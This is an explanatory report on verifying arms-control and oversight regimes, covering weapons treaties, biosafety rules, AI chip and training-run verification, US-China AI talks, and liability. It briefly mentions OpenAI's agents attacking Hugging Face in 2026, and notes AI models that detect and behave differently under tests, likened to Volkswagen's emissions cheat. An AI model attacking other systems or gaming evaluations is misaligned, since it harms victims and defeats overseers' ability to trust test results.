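Verification can detect a breach without stopping it. In 1992, measurements by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the IAEA reported it to the UN Security Council in 1993. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

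The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, reaches further into private industry by opening roughly 5,000 chemical plants to inspection. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, inspectors visited about 240 a year, so an average plant could expect a visit about every 20 years, and a riskier one more often. Any member can also demand a short-notice challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. No member has ever done so, probably because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing and invite retaliation.

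By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared, under inspectors' supervision. But Syria, which joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, later used sarin and chlorine, according to investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

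### Why biology is harder to inspect

Plutonium does not multiply, so a shortage in the accounts may indicate that some has been diverted. An inspector learns very little from counting vials of bacteria, because a laboratory can regrow a culture from one vial. A single bacterium that divided every half-hour would in theory have about 280 trillion descendants after a day. A weapons programme can therefore destroy its stock before a visit and grow it again afterwards.

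A vaccine company grows bacteria in the same kind of tank that a weapons programme would use, and the work can fit into an ordinary building that satellites would not pick out. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, therefore bans biological agents according to their purpose. Members may keep types and quantities that they can justify for peaceful or protective work. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that judging a country's compliance often means judging its intent.

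UN inspectors uncovered a biological weapons programme in Iraq after the Gulf War. They found that the country had imported nearly 40 tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use, and that it could not account for much of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme. But the inspectors had needed four years and powers that no government would accept voluntarily, which the Security Council had imposed on Iraq after its defeat.

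### What the Soviet Union got away with

The Soviet Union was one of the new convention's three depositary states. At about the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as civilian makers of medicines and vaccines. The Soviet biological weapons programme as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

Patrick and Barton (2024), in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, describe two accidents that Moscow concealed. In 1971 smallpox escaped from a weapons site near the Kazakh town of Aralsk and killed three people. The convention did not exist then, but it had been in force for four years when anthrax leaked at Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some American scientists found plausible. The US government did not, but it had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned how large the programme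 was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

The Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop or expose its largest known breach for about fifteen years. When American and British experts visited four Soviet Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, they saw test chambers and production capacity that were hard to explain by civilian needs. Their hosts denied having a weapons program, and the military laboratories stayed closed. Routine inspections would probably have raised suspicion much earlier, but they might not have produced proof.

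Without verification, even a country that keeps its promise has no good way to prove it. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, when President Nixon called their consequences unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his Soviet colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too, a mistake that verification could have corrected.

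### How the 2001 protocol collapsed

Members first tried to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention with voluntary reports. From 1987 they were supposed to share information every year about vaccine plants, defence research and unusual outbreaks. By 1995 only 70 of the 139 members had sent any reports, and only 11 had reported every year.

Government experts then studied whether verification was feasible, and concluded in 1993 that declarations combined with inspections could increase confidence in compliance and deter violations. Negotiations on a binding protocol followed. In April 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise with four parts:

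- Countries would have to declare the defence laboratories and biotechnology plants that they could most easily turn to weapons work.
- A member with questions about a declaration could ask for consultations, which might lead to a visit.
- Inspectors would visit randomly chosen declared sites to check that the declarations were accurate.
- Members could demand short-notice investigations of any suspicious site, declared or not, and of any alleged attack.

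Most delegations were willing to negotiate on this basis. But the new George W. Bush administration reviewed the text and found 37 serious problems. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch violators, would create a false sense of security, would burden drug and biotechnology companies, and might expose secrets about US defenses against biological attack. On 25 July 2001 the United States withdrew from the talks. The other delegations considered continuing without it but quickly gave up the idea.

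Supporters of the protocol admitted its flaws, but thought it struck a reasonable balance between access and secrecy. Opponents were right that random visits to declared sites could not have found a secret weapons plant, and that a company could lose a valuable production strain if an inspector took a sample of it. But the protocol also provided for investigations of undeclared sites, and chemical companies had already accepted inspectors. The objection about false security would also apply to the existing convention, which banned the weapons but had no system for verifying compliance.

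The anthrax letters killed five Americans that autumn. At a conference in November, John Bolton, who led the US delegation, accused six countries of violating the ban and declared the protocol "dead". He proposed nine voluntary measures instead, including national laws against possessing biological weapons, an ethical code for scientists and stronger disease surveillance. On the last day, the Americans demanded that the conference disband the group that had negotiated the protocol. Other delegations refused, and Tóth suspended the conference for a year to keep it from failing altogether.

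Issues in Science and Technology judged these measures useful against terrorists but too weak against governments. One of them relies on the UN secretary-general, who since 1987 has been able to investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack without waiting for a vote. In 1992 UN teams investigated claims of chemical attacks in Mozambique and Azerbaijan and concluded that both were false. But in the early 1980s investigators had reached no firm conclusion about alleged attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, because the accused governments kept them away from the sites. The United States wanted every member to accept such investigations, but a country that refuses entry breaks no law unless a treaty requires it to let investigators in.

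### The working group's last sessions

Negotiators did not seriously return to verification for two decades. Complaining to the Security Council has also proved a weak remedy. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running illegal biological laboratories, and the council rejected its request for an investigation. The five permanent members can veto any action against themselves or their allies. According to Patrick and Barton, the US government believes that both Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes.

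In December 2022 the members set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with compliance and verification on its agenda. Its recommendations are due at a review conference in 2027. After its August 2026 session, the group had one session left and five days to negotiate its final report, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The delegates had made progress on a body to review new science, including how often it should report. They remained deeply divided over whether states could restrict exports of biological materials and equipment, since some wanted easier access for peaceful work. No final report or agreed verification system appears to have been made public by early December.

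In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and develop an AI system for checking compliance that everyone could trust. He did not explain in the speech how the system would work. Software could plausibly compare satellite images, shipping records and scientific papers to find a laboratory whose purchases don't match its stated research, as UN inspectors did by hand in Iraq.

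AI might help inspectors decide which laboratories to visit, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and gives nobody the right to make such visits. Suppose ten of 10,000 laboratories are secretly making weapons. Software that catches 90% of the guilty laboratories and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones would produce nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones, and somebody would have to visit every flagged laboratory to tell which were which. The software would also have the most data on countries that publish a lot, and a government accused on the basis of its results would ask who built it.

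### What could outsiders check about AI?

Like plutonium, the most capable AI models are hard to produce. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and which use a lot of electricity. Once trained, however, the model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, much as a sample of bacteria can be grown into more. An agreement on AI would therefore be easiest to verify during training.

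Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically uses about 40% of that capacity. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, would need about 32,000 such chips for 90 days. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. A site like that would be difficult to hide from satellites and electricity companies. A run at the European threshold of 10^25 would need only about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, and could go unnoticed in an ordinary data centre. The number of chips and the power needed for either run fall every year as chips improve.

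| What to check | How | State of the methods | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, serial numbers, location checks | Records exist, and location checks are new | Smuggled chips, and customers who rent chips abroad |
| Data centres | Satellite images, power use, visits | Usable now for the largest sites | What the computers are doing |
| Training runs | Logs and saved copies that an inspector can test | Research proposals and prototypes | Small runs, and runs on hidden chips |
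| Evaluations | Inspectors test the model themselves | In use within countries, mostly by invitation | Models that recognise tests, and versions the developer hides |

A system for checking training runs might work like this. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of how it trained each model, and an inspector could take a sample of chips and check that their snapshots fit the records. If a country has *N* registered chips and uses *k* of them for a forbidden run, an inspector who examines *s* at random finds at least one with a probability of about

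1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*s*

If 32,000 of a million registered chips are used for the forbidden run, an inspector who examines 100 of the million has a 96% chance of catching it. If the run uses only 3,200 chips, the chance falls to 27%, and the inspector would need to examine about 930 to raise it to 95%.

The calculation assumes that the snapshots are honest and that every chip is on the register. Governments would have to trust hardware that the other side might have tampered with, and nobody has tried such a system between rivals. A country could hide a secret store of chips and escape detection no matter how many registered chips inspectors examined. Iraq evaded nuclear inspectors in the same way. Smugglers have already moved restricted chips into China. Knowing where a chip is also does not reveal who is using it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve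 humans, Bessent says* reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips for China, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

Even a perfect count of chips would leave large gaps. Developers keep getting the same ability from less computing power, so a limit set this year might allow a more dangerous model next year. Someone can adapt an existing open-weight model with very few chips. An inspector watching a data centre also cannot tell whether a finished model is safe. Testing can help, but the developer would have to show a foreign inspector its most valuable product. Drug companies raised the same conflict between access and secrecy in 2001, and it would be worse between military rivals.

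### The US-China dialogue

Most of the strongest models come from the United States and China, so an understanding between the two would cover much of the field without a worldwide treaty. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments took a small step by promising a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

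The leaders' own statements differed more. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi Jinping said AI must always remain under human control.

On 11 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the US and China would use their AI dialogue to share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such alerts could have been useful in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If a similar attack crossed a border, the target's government might mistake it for a deliberate act by the other state. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds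 Remain Unclear* (2026) found that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. Without those details, it is hard to see how either side could accuse the other of breaking the arrangement.

The governments had promised another exchange in November. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took this to mean the leaders' next meeting, which they held in Shenzhen on 19 November. There is no public sign of a separate expert session. China pledged greater cooperation on AI in its summary of the meeting, but the United States had not published its own by the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

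Bessent then announced a more specific result, that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The difference could be very large in a war. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks, so no text settles which version the leaders accepted. In 2024 President Biden and Xi had at least put in writing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement includes a way to check whether the countries comply.

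Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their governments still treat each other's AI industries as threats, and Trump has rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI.

### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. A panel of 40 scientists assesses the evidence on risks and benefits, and a Global Dialogue brings governments together once a year. Both deal only with civilian AI, and neither can inspect anything.

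In November 2026, after more than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two more years drafting an international instrument on weapons that select and attack targets without human control, but did not agree that it would be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 countries had supported negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The countries with the most advanced weapons would have the most to give up, but a treaty without them would not cover the weapons that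 worry people most.

### Rules that need no treaty

Shared technical standards are an easier place to start, because engineers can agree on a test without waiting for diplomats to agree on a law. An international standard for synthetic DNA published in 2024 covers screening, and a Geneva non-profit offers suppliers free software for checking sequences. Standards make it possible to compare suppliers in different countries, but they are voluntary.

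One country's law can also spread through trade. Companies often follow European rules everywhere to avoid making two versions of a product, which lawyers call the "Brussels effect". For AI, the effect should be strongest for rules on training, since a developer is unlikely to train a second model just for Europe. It is weaker for rules on features that a company can switch off by country. Companies can also keep products out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its new models from the European Union, citing uncertainty about the rules there. Market access gives regulators no influence over an army's private model or a laboratory that sells nothing.

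An American law on DNA screening would reach many foreign suppliers in the same way, but not those that sell only in China. ChinaTalk argues that Washington and Beijing should therefore discuss screening in their AI talks. It distinguishes two kinds of cooperation. Under "contingent" cooperation, such as arms control, a country that keeps its word is worse off if the other cheats, so each needs to verify the other. Under "demonstrated" cooperation, each country does something it wants to do anyway and shows the other that it has done so.

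Screening fits the second kind well, because American screening would still make dangerous DNA harder to buy in America if China failed to enforce its rules. China also has its own reasons to act. It does not want another pandemic to start there, and its open AI models have weaker safeguards against biological misuse. It already checks the identity of most of its population, which should make customer checks easier. Chinese researchers are also raising the subject more often.

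The United States and China could check each other's DNA suppliers with agreed test orders, much as American officials plan to test their own, without sending inspectors into laboratories. Adding China's suppliers made a large difference in the simplified model of DNA buyers. Screening threatens neither country's military position, but it would do nothing about a state weapons programme.

### Do treaties bind only the honest?

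Sceptics say that treaties restrain only countries that would have behaved well anyway. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and ignored it. Around 2002, about a dozen countries, several of them members of the convention, were thought to have active biological weapons programmes. Inspections also take up honest companies' time and may reveal their secrets, while a cheat moves its work to an undeclared site. Treaties also do not bind terrorist groups, which do not sign them. Sceptics think a weak treaty may be worse than none, because it encourages honest governments to relax.

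Supporters reply that a pathogen or a copied AI model can cross borders, so even excellent national laws leave a country exposed to its neighbours' mistakes. A treaty also changes what governments do at home. The United States did not make it a crime to acquire a biological weapon until 1989, when it did so to carry out its duties under the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Alliances and the cost of a bomb partly explain this, but inspections also reassured many countries that their neighbours were not building one.

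The sceptics' argument is strongest when a government is determined to cheat. It is much weaker for accidents, since the laboratories and AI companies that cause them are mostly trying to follow the rules. Rules that bind only the honest can therefore address most of that risk. Even imperfect verification can also hinder a cheat by forcing a secret programme to stay smaller, move more slowly and involve fewer people, each of whom might defect as Pasechnik did.

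For now, inspectors can measure only nuclear material well. Large AI training runs could be next if governments start registering chips before a dangerous model can be trained with far fewer of them. Biology will probably never allow the same precision, so agreements there should focus on what outsiders can see, such as whether a supplier screens its orders.

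## What is the case against mandatory oversight?

Opponents of treaties worry mainly about countries that cheat. Critics of mandatory domestic oversight add that rules can do harm even when everyone obeys them, for example by slowing the research that protects people from epidemics or by giving officials powers that are hard to take back.

### Do the rules hold back useful research?

The best evidence comes from the American select agent programme, because Congress tightened the rules for a short list of pathogens in 2001 and 2002 but not for other microbes. In a 2010 study, Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University counted scientific papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after the change, and compared the counts with American research funding. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that was not on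 the list. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives the averages, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost per paper also rose by about 50% for the unregulated bacterium, so something besides the law was raising costs. If anthrax and Ebola research would have followed the same trend without the law, the remaining increase is a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

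The law may not explain all of that remainder either. Funding for biodefence rose steeply after the anthrax letters, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money may publish fewer papers per dollar while it builds laboratories and trains people. Morse adds that the study did not account for the kind of research or the cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Morse co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules and has reason to defend them, but Dias and her colleagues also acknowledged that their data were soft. The laws probably made the work more expensive but did not stop it, since the total number of papers on both pathogens rose after 2002 and more institutions took part.

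Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, interviewed scientists about delays. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, said she needed about a month to get clearance for the highest-security laboratory in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months to enter even the less secure laboratory where they trained, partly because of the army's own rules. Hensley had also spent nine months trying to get a sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan.

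Mandatory rules may discourage scientists from starting some research, which is hard to measure because research that never starts produces no papers. Casadevall and Relman (2010) looked for signs of this effect by comparing research on two features of anthrax bacteria that help cause disease, a toxin and a protective capsule. Scientists could study the toxin in a weakened strain that was exempt from the rules, but every strain with a capsule was regulated. A search found 1,049 papers on the toxin and 171 on the capsule. The difference matters because parts of the capsule can work in a vaccine. Casadevall and Relman think the regulations are the most likely explanation, but they also note that anthrax toxins have medical uses, which could attract researchers with no interest in anthrax itself.

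The most worrying losses may be in the laboratories that diagnose disease, which are among the first to handle samples in an outbreak. *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) reports accounts of several public health and veterinary laboratories giving up work on select agents because of the cost of security and staff checks, which could exceed $2,000 a person for the most dangerous agents. Diagnostic laboratories often share their space, so they would have to vet nearly everyone, whereas a university can confine such work to a few people and rooms. Berger and colleagues spoke to a limited number of people and could not say how common such withdrawals were.

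Few of the scientists who work under these rules want to abolish them. In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate select agents. Their complaints are mostly about problems that could be fixed, for example with separate funding for compliance, more consistent inspections and less paperwork. As an example of the paperwork, Casman cited having to record exact volumes when moving a sample between containers in the same laboratory.

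The benefits are even harder to measure than the costs. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and they lost one sample in 3,412 transfers. But thefts might have been just as rare without the rules. *Trimming tiers* (2025), a study of the select agent list, notes that there is no mechanism for evaluating whether the rules reduce the risk.

People who expect regulation to destroy an industry often cite nuclear power. Johnson and Prosnitz dispute this example. Orders for new American reactors had stopped before the Three Mile Island accident led to tougher rules, because new reactors were no longer economical.

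### Are the rules aimed at yesterday's threats?

Officials added the SARS virus to the select agent list in 2012, nine years after the epidemic. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the list also covers whole viral genomes but not shorter sequences of concern. This gap matters more as DNA synthesis improves. AI laws that rely on computing thresholds could become outdated even faster.

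The usual answer, writing regular reviews into the law as S. 3741 would for DNA screening, has had discouraging results for the select agent list. Congress has required a review of that list every two years since 2002. *Trimming tiers* traces the list's growth from 46 agents in 1996 to 79 in 2008. It shrank to 66 only after a presidential order. The top tier, which carries the strictest rules, has gained two agents since 2012 and lost none.

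Reviewers can find it easier to add a pathogen than to remove one, because an official who removes it may be blamed for a later attack. They did once remove soybean rust, a crop disease, partly because farmers urgently needed research on it. *Trimming tiers* proposes published thresholds for removal, based partly on whether good vaccines and treatments are available. The American endangered species list already has stated criteria for removing a species. A review clause would be more useful if it included a similar test.

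Performance standards also help, because they specify a result and leave the method to the company. NIST, for example, could send DNA suppliers new kinds of test order as threats change, without waiting for a new policy. But companies may learn to pass the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars met American emission limits in the laboratory because their software detected the test, and AI models can now detect some of the tests they are given. Testers therefore have to keep changing their tests.

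Another approach is to regulate the people who do the work. According to Morse, Germany has since 1900 required scientists who work with dangerous pathogens to have suitable training and a state licence, so its system depends less on predicting which pathogen someone might turn into a weapon. *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), by a National Academies committee, suggested supplementing the legal list with an advisory system, which could provide information more quickly because it would not be regulatory. Scientists and suppliers can act on advice that changes every week, although prosecutors need a fixed list so that people know what is illegal.

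### Who can afford to comply?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Large companies can benefit from strict rules because they spread the fixed costs over more sales. Suppose a screening law costs every DNA supplier $200,000 a year in staff and audits. A supplier with 100,000 orders a year would pay $2 an order, while one with 2,000 would pay $100, enough to double the price of a cheap gene.

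AEI's paper on DNA screening argues that regulatory capture is unlikely in this market. Four companies control much of the bulk trade, but economies of scale in manufacturing already keep new entrants out. Smaller suppliers mostly sell long or unusually difficult sequences, for which screening is a small part of the cost. Free software also lowers the cost of screening. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists interviewed for the paper said their biggest screening cost came from not knowing what counted as good enough, and a clear legal standard would reduce that cost for everyone.

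This is a good reply for DNA, although two of the paper's three authors work for an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, and much of the evidence comes from the authors' own interviews. The paper also suggests lighter documentation for start-ups that already work closely with their customers. That would ease the burden, but a dangerous buyer might look for such a supplier. It would be safer to cut the paperwork for small companies but still send them the same test orders as everyone else.

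The dispute is sharper in AI. In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. The state laws passed since then exempt smaller companies from most duties, which gives his charge little support. Licensing would carry a greater risk of regulatory capture. The agency would need staff who understand frontier models, and most people with that expertise work for the leading developers. It might also treat those developers' methods as the standard.

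Companies can also capture a regulator by keeping it weak. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, has helped fund Leading the Future's campaign against AI regulation, which would be odd if strict rules simply benefited the largest developers. The developers evidently disagree about which rules would help them, so their support or opposition is little evidence of whether a rule is good.

### Will the work move abroad or underground?

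Mandatory oversight might drive some research abroad. After President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, Roger Pedersen, a prominent American stem cell researcher, moved to Cambridge in England. More of the work stayed in the United States with other funding. In 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion on stem cell research, which paid for much of what the federal government would not fund.

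People in biodefence fear a similar loss. Berger and colleagues warn that trained scientists could take their skills to foreign laboratories, though they did not count any who had. DNA manufacturing can move abroad more easily than scientists can. Researchers consulted for AEI's paper said that American biotechnology companies were already sending more of their cheap bulk orders to China before there was any general legal duty to screen.

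Lawmakers can reduce companies' incentive to move abroad by regulating sales to their own country instead of production inside it, as S. 3741 would for DNA. AI laws can likewise cover any model a company offers in the country, although a small country has less bargaining power because its market is smaller.

A separate concern is that work could go underground. Casadevall and Relman point out that several listed bacteria occur in nature, so restrictions on laboratories cannot keep a determined person from getting them. But secrecy also puts a weapons maker at a serious disadvantage. Aum Shinrikyo avoided the collections that supply legitimate scientists, and this probably contributed to its failure. Most laboratories that might have a serious accident do ordinary, published work and need grants, customers and staff, so they have little to gain by hiding.

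### Can openness help an attacker?

In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily people could make them. A government that publishes a ranked list of the most dangerous pathogens might help terrorists in the same way. Disclosures can also reveal weak points. An AI developer that describes its safeguards in detail shows intruders what they have to get past, and public lists of certified DNA suppliers carry a similar risk.

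Most pathogens on the select agent list were already known from textbooks and old state weapons programmes, so publishing their names probably added little. A database of sequences of concern is more sensitive. SecureDNA, a free screening service, compares encrypted orders with a protected database, so customers cannot read the database and the service cannot read their orders. California also lets AI developers redact details from their published safety frameworks.

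However, secrecy also prevents outside scrutiny, as with the DNA supplier tests that were never published. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules and overall results but give the details only to inspectors and the companies that must fix the faults. Zawahiri's memo is also more a reason to be wary of alarming speeches than of regulation.

### Supervising suppliers or watching everyone

The most serious objection concerns the power that oversight may involve. Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that stopping every small group from using an easily made weapon might require watching everyone. He described one possible system, in which people would wear cameras on necklace-like tags and AI software would check the recordings.

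The economist Bryan Caplan thinks efforts to control dangerous technologies could do more harm than the technologies themselves. In a post on the economics website Econlib (2005), he wrote that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they did not last long. Soviet killing fell sharply after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. China's regime began to relax its rule after Mao's death. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) asks what could make such a regime permanent. Past regimes tended to soften when a new leader took over, and their citizens could see that people in freer countries lived better. Improved surveillance could help a ruler find dissenters and choose loyal successors, and a world government would have no freer neighbours.

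Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. Spread evenly, that is about 0.005% a year, far below the 0.3% that specialists gave for a major human-caused epidemic. But a thousand-year tyranny would do far more harm than such an epidemic. Econlib (2008) quotes his warning that people who seek world government to prevent catastrophes "could easily be paving the way for the greater threat of totalitarianism".

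Bostrom shares some of this fear. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but identifies what a general defence would require. In the paper, he accepts that building such a system would be risky even if nobody intended oppression. He suggests dividing control among several independent bodies and showing each official only the information needed for a decision. These safeguards might fail during the emergency that led a government to activate the system.

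The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism* cites another passage in which Bostrom says that surveillance might have to be in place before the dangerous technology exists. People would have to give up their privacy for protection against something that might never arrive. The system would also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, police worldwide would have about 8,000 innocent people to investigate daily.

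All of this applies with less force to the rules legislators are now considering. About 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, and far fewer develop frontier AI. Inspectors would see these companies' business records and test results, and would not monitor people who never order DNA or train a large model. A company can also challenge a decision in court, which is much harder for someone who doesn't know the police are watching.

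Narrow controls can turn into broad surveillance, though. A central database of DNA orders would record what thousands of scientists are working on, and officials might later use it for other purposes. Benchtop synthesizers could also increase the number of sites that need checking from a few hundred to many thousands. Critics of surveillance therefore have a reason to support narrow controls early, while a few suppliers still serve nearly everyone. If the technology spreads first, much broader monitoring may be the only option left to a frightened government.

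### Would resilience do more good?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main approach to AI should be preparing society to withstand attacks. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few approved companies because such limits become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies fails.

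Narayanan and Kapoor would put more of the defences where attacks arrive. When a model is asked to write a marketing email, there is no way to tell from the request whether the user plans to use it for fraud, but an email provider can detect a suspicious link and block the message. Events in 2026 partly support them, since Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to report the attack by OpenAI's agents. But those agents did in days what defenders would have had years to prepare for under the gradual progress the essay describes. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose controls on who may have the technology, but they favour legal transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems.

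Biological defences take longer to repair than software. Regulators authorised the first widely tested COVID-19 vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Johnson and Prosnitz describe American programmes meant to adapt vaccines to new threats within months or even weeks. Several governments now aim for 100 days, but a fast epidemic could still spread widely before a vaccine was ready.

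Clean air can help sooner because it works even against a virus nobody has identified. If each infected person infects 2.5 others and each round of infection takes five days, the twentieth round, on day 100, would contain 2.5^20, or about 91 million, new infections. If filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light already in buildings cut transmission by 40%, each person would infect 1.5 others, and the twentieth round would contain about 3,300. The real reduction might be smaller, since people also infect one another at home and outdoors, but even a modest one would give vaccine makers more time.

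Vaccination can also make a weapon less attractive. Casadevall and Relman observe that smallpox would have been a much less effective weapon when nearly everyone was vaccinated against it. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a commenter argues that very good vaccines or protective equipment could defeat even an easily made biological weapon without mass surveillance. Unlike most oversight, these measures would also save lives in natural epidemics, so they are worth buying even if no attack occurs.

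Resilience has weaknesses too. An attacker might design a pathogen to evade existing vaccines, and the people infected first would get little benefit from a new one. Preparation also depends on public money that politicians tend to cut in years without a crisis. The American national stockpile gave out most of its high-grade masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and still had too few when COVID-19 arrived.

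Some resilience measures also need to be mandatory. A landlord who installs better air filters pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to tenants and the people they would have infected. Building codes could solve this, but they are mandatory too. If oversight halved the chance of an engineered epidemic and resilience halved the deaths from one, expected deaths would fall by three-quarters, so there is a good case for both.

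### Could liability and insurance replace rules?

Liability appeals to critics of regulation because no official has to decide in advance which safeguards are best. A negligence rule requires victims to show that a company failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes the company pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. Either way, a company that expects to pay has a reason to find the cheapest effective precautions, and it usually knows its own technology better than a regulator does.

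The incentive weakens once the harm exceeds what the company can pay, because the company can't lose more than its assets. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets could cause an accident that does $1 trillion of damage, and a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of such an accident by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard is worth $1 billion a year to society but only $50 million a year to the company. A company that cared only about its own losses would refuse to pay $100 million a year for it.

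The American law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed fixing this by making companies pay extra for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. If there were 100 such accidents for every catastrophe, a court could add a hundredth of the unpaid $950 billion, or $9.5 billion, to the damages for each accident. The company could afford that, and the expected payments would match the harm. But someone would have to estimate the ratio of near misses to catastrophes, and a company might try harder to conceal near misses if each one cost it billions.

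Compulsory insurance gives insurers a financial stake in their clients' safety. Trout notes that an insurer can inspect clients, charge risky ones more, make them pay part of each loss and require certain precautions. But an insured company has less reason to be careful because the insurer will pay, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurance therefore improves safety only if the insurer's efforts more than offset this effect.

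In the example, a law might require the developer to carry $100 billion of insurance on top of its own assets. The developer and its insurer together would have a reason to spend up to $150 million a year on the safeguard, three times as much as the developer alone. That would be enough to buy the $100 million safeguard, but far less than the safeguard is worth to society.

American nuclear operators must already carry insurance. Each buys a policy for its own plant and must contribute to a shared fund after a large accident anywhere in the country, which brings total coverage to roughly $16 billion. A 1957 law caps the industry's liability at that amount, so the public would bear much of any larger loss unless Congress found another way to pay. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at well over $100 billion.

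For AI, Trout recommends a narrow insurance mandate that covers only catastrophic risks, and thinks a broad requirement for shallow cover would be worse. The narrow mandate would encourage the major developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally jointly owned, and would bar each from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Joint owners would have to pay for one another's accidents, which would give them a strong reason to inspect one another, as nuclear operators do.

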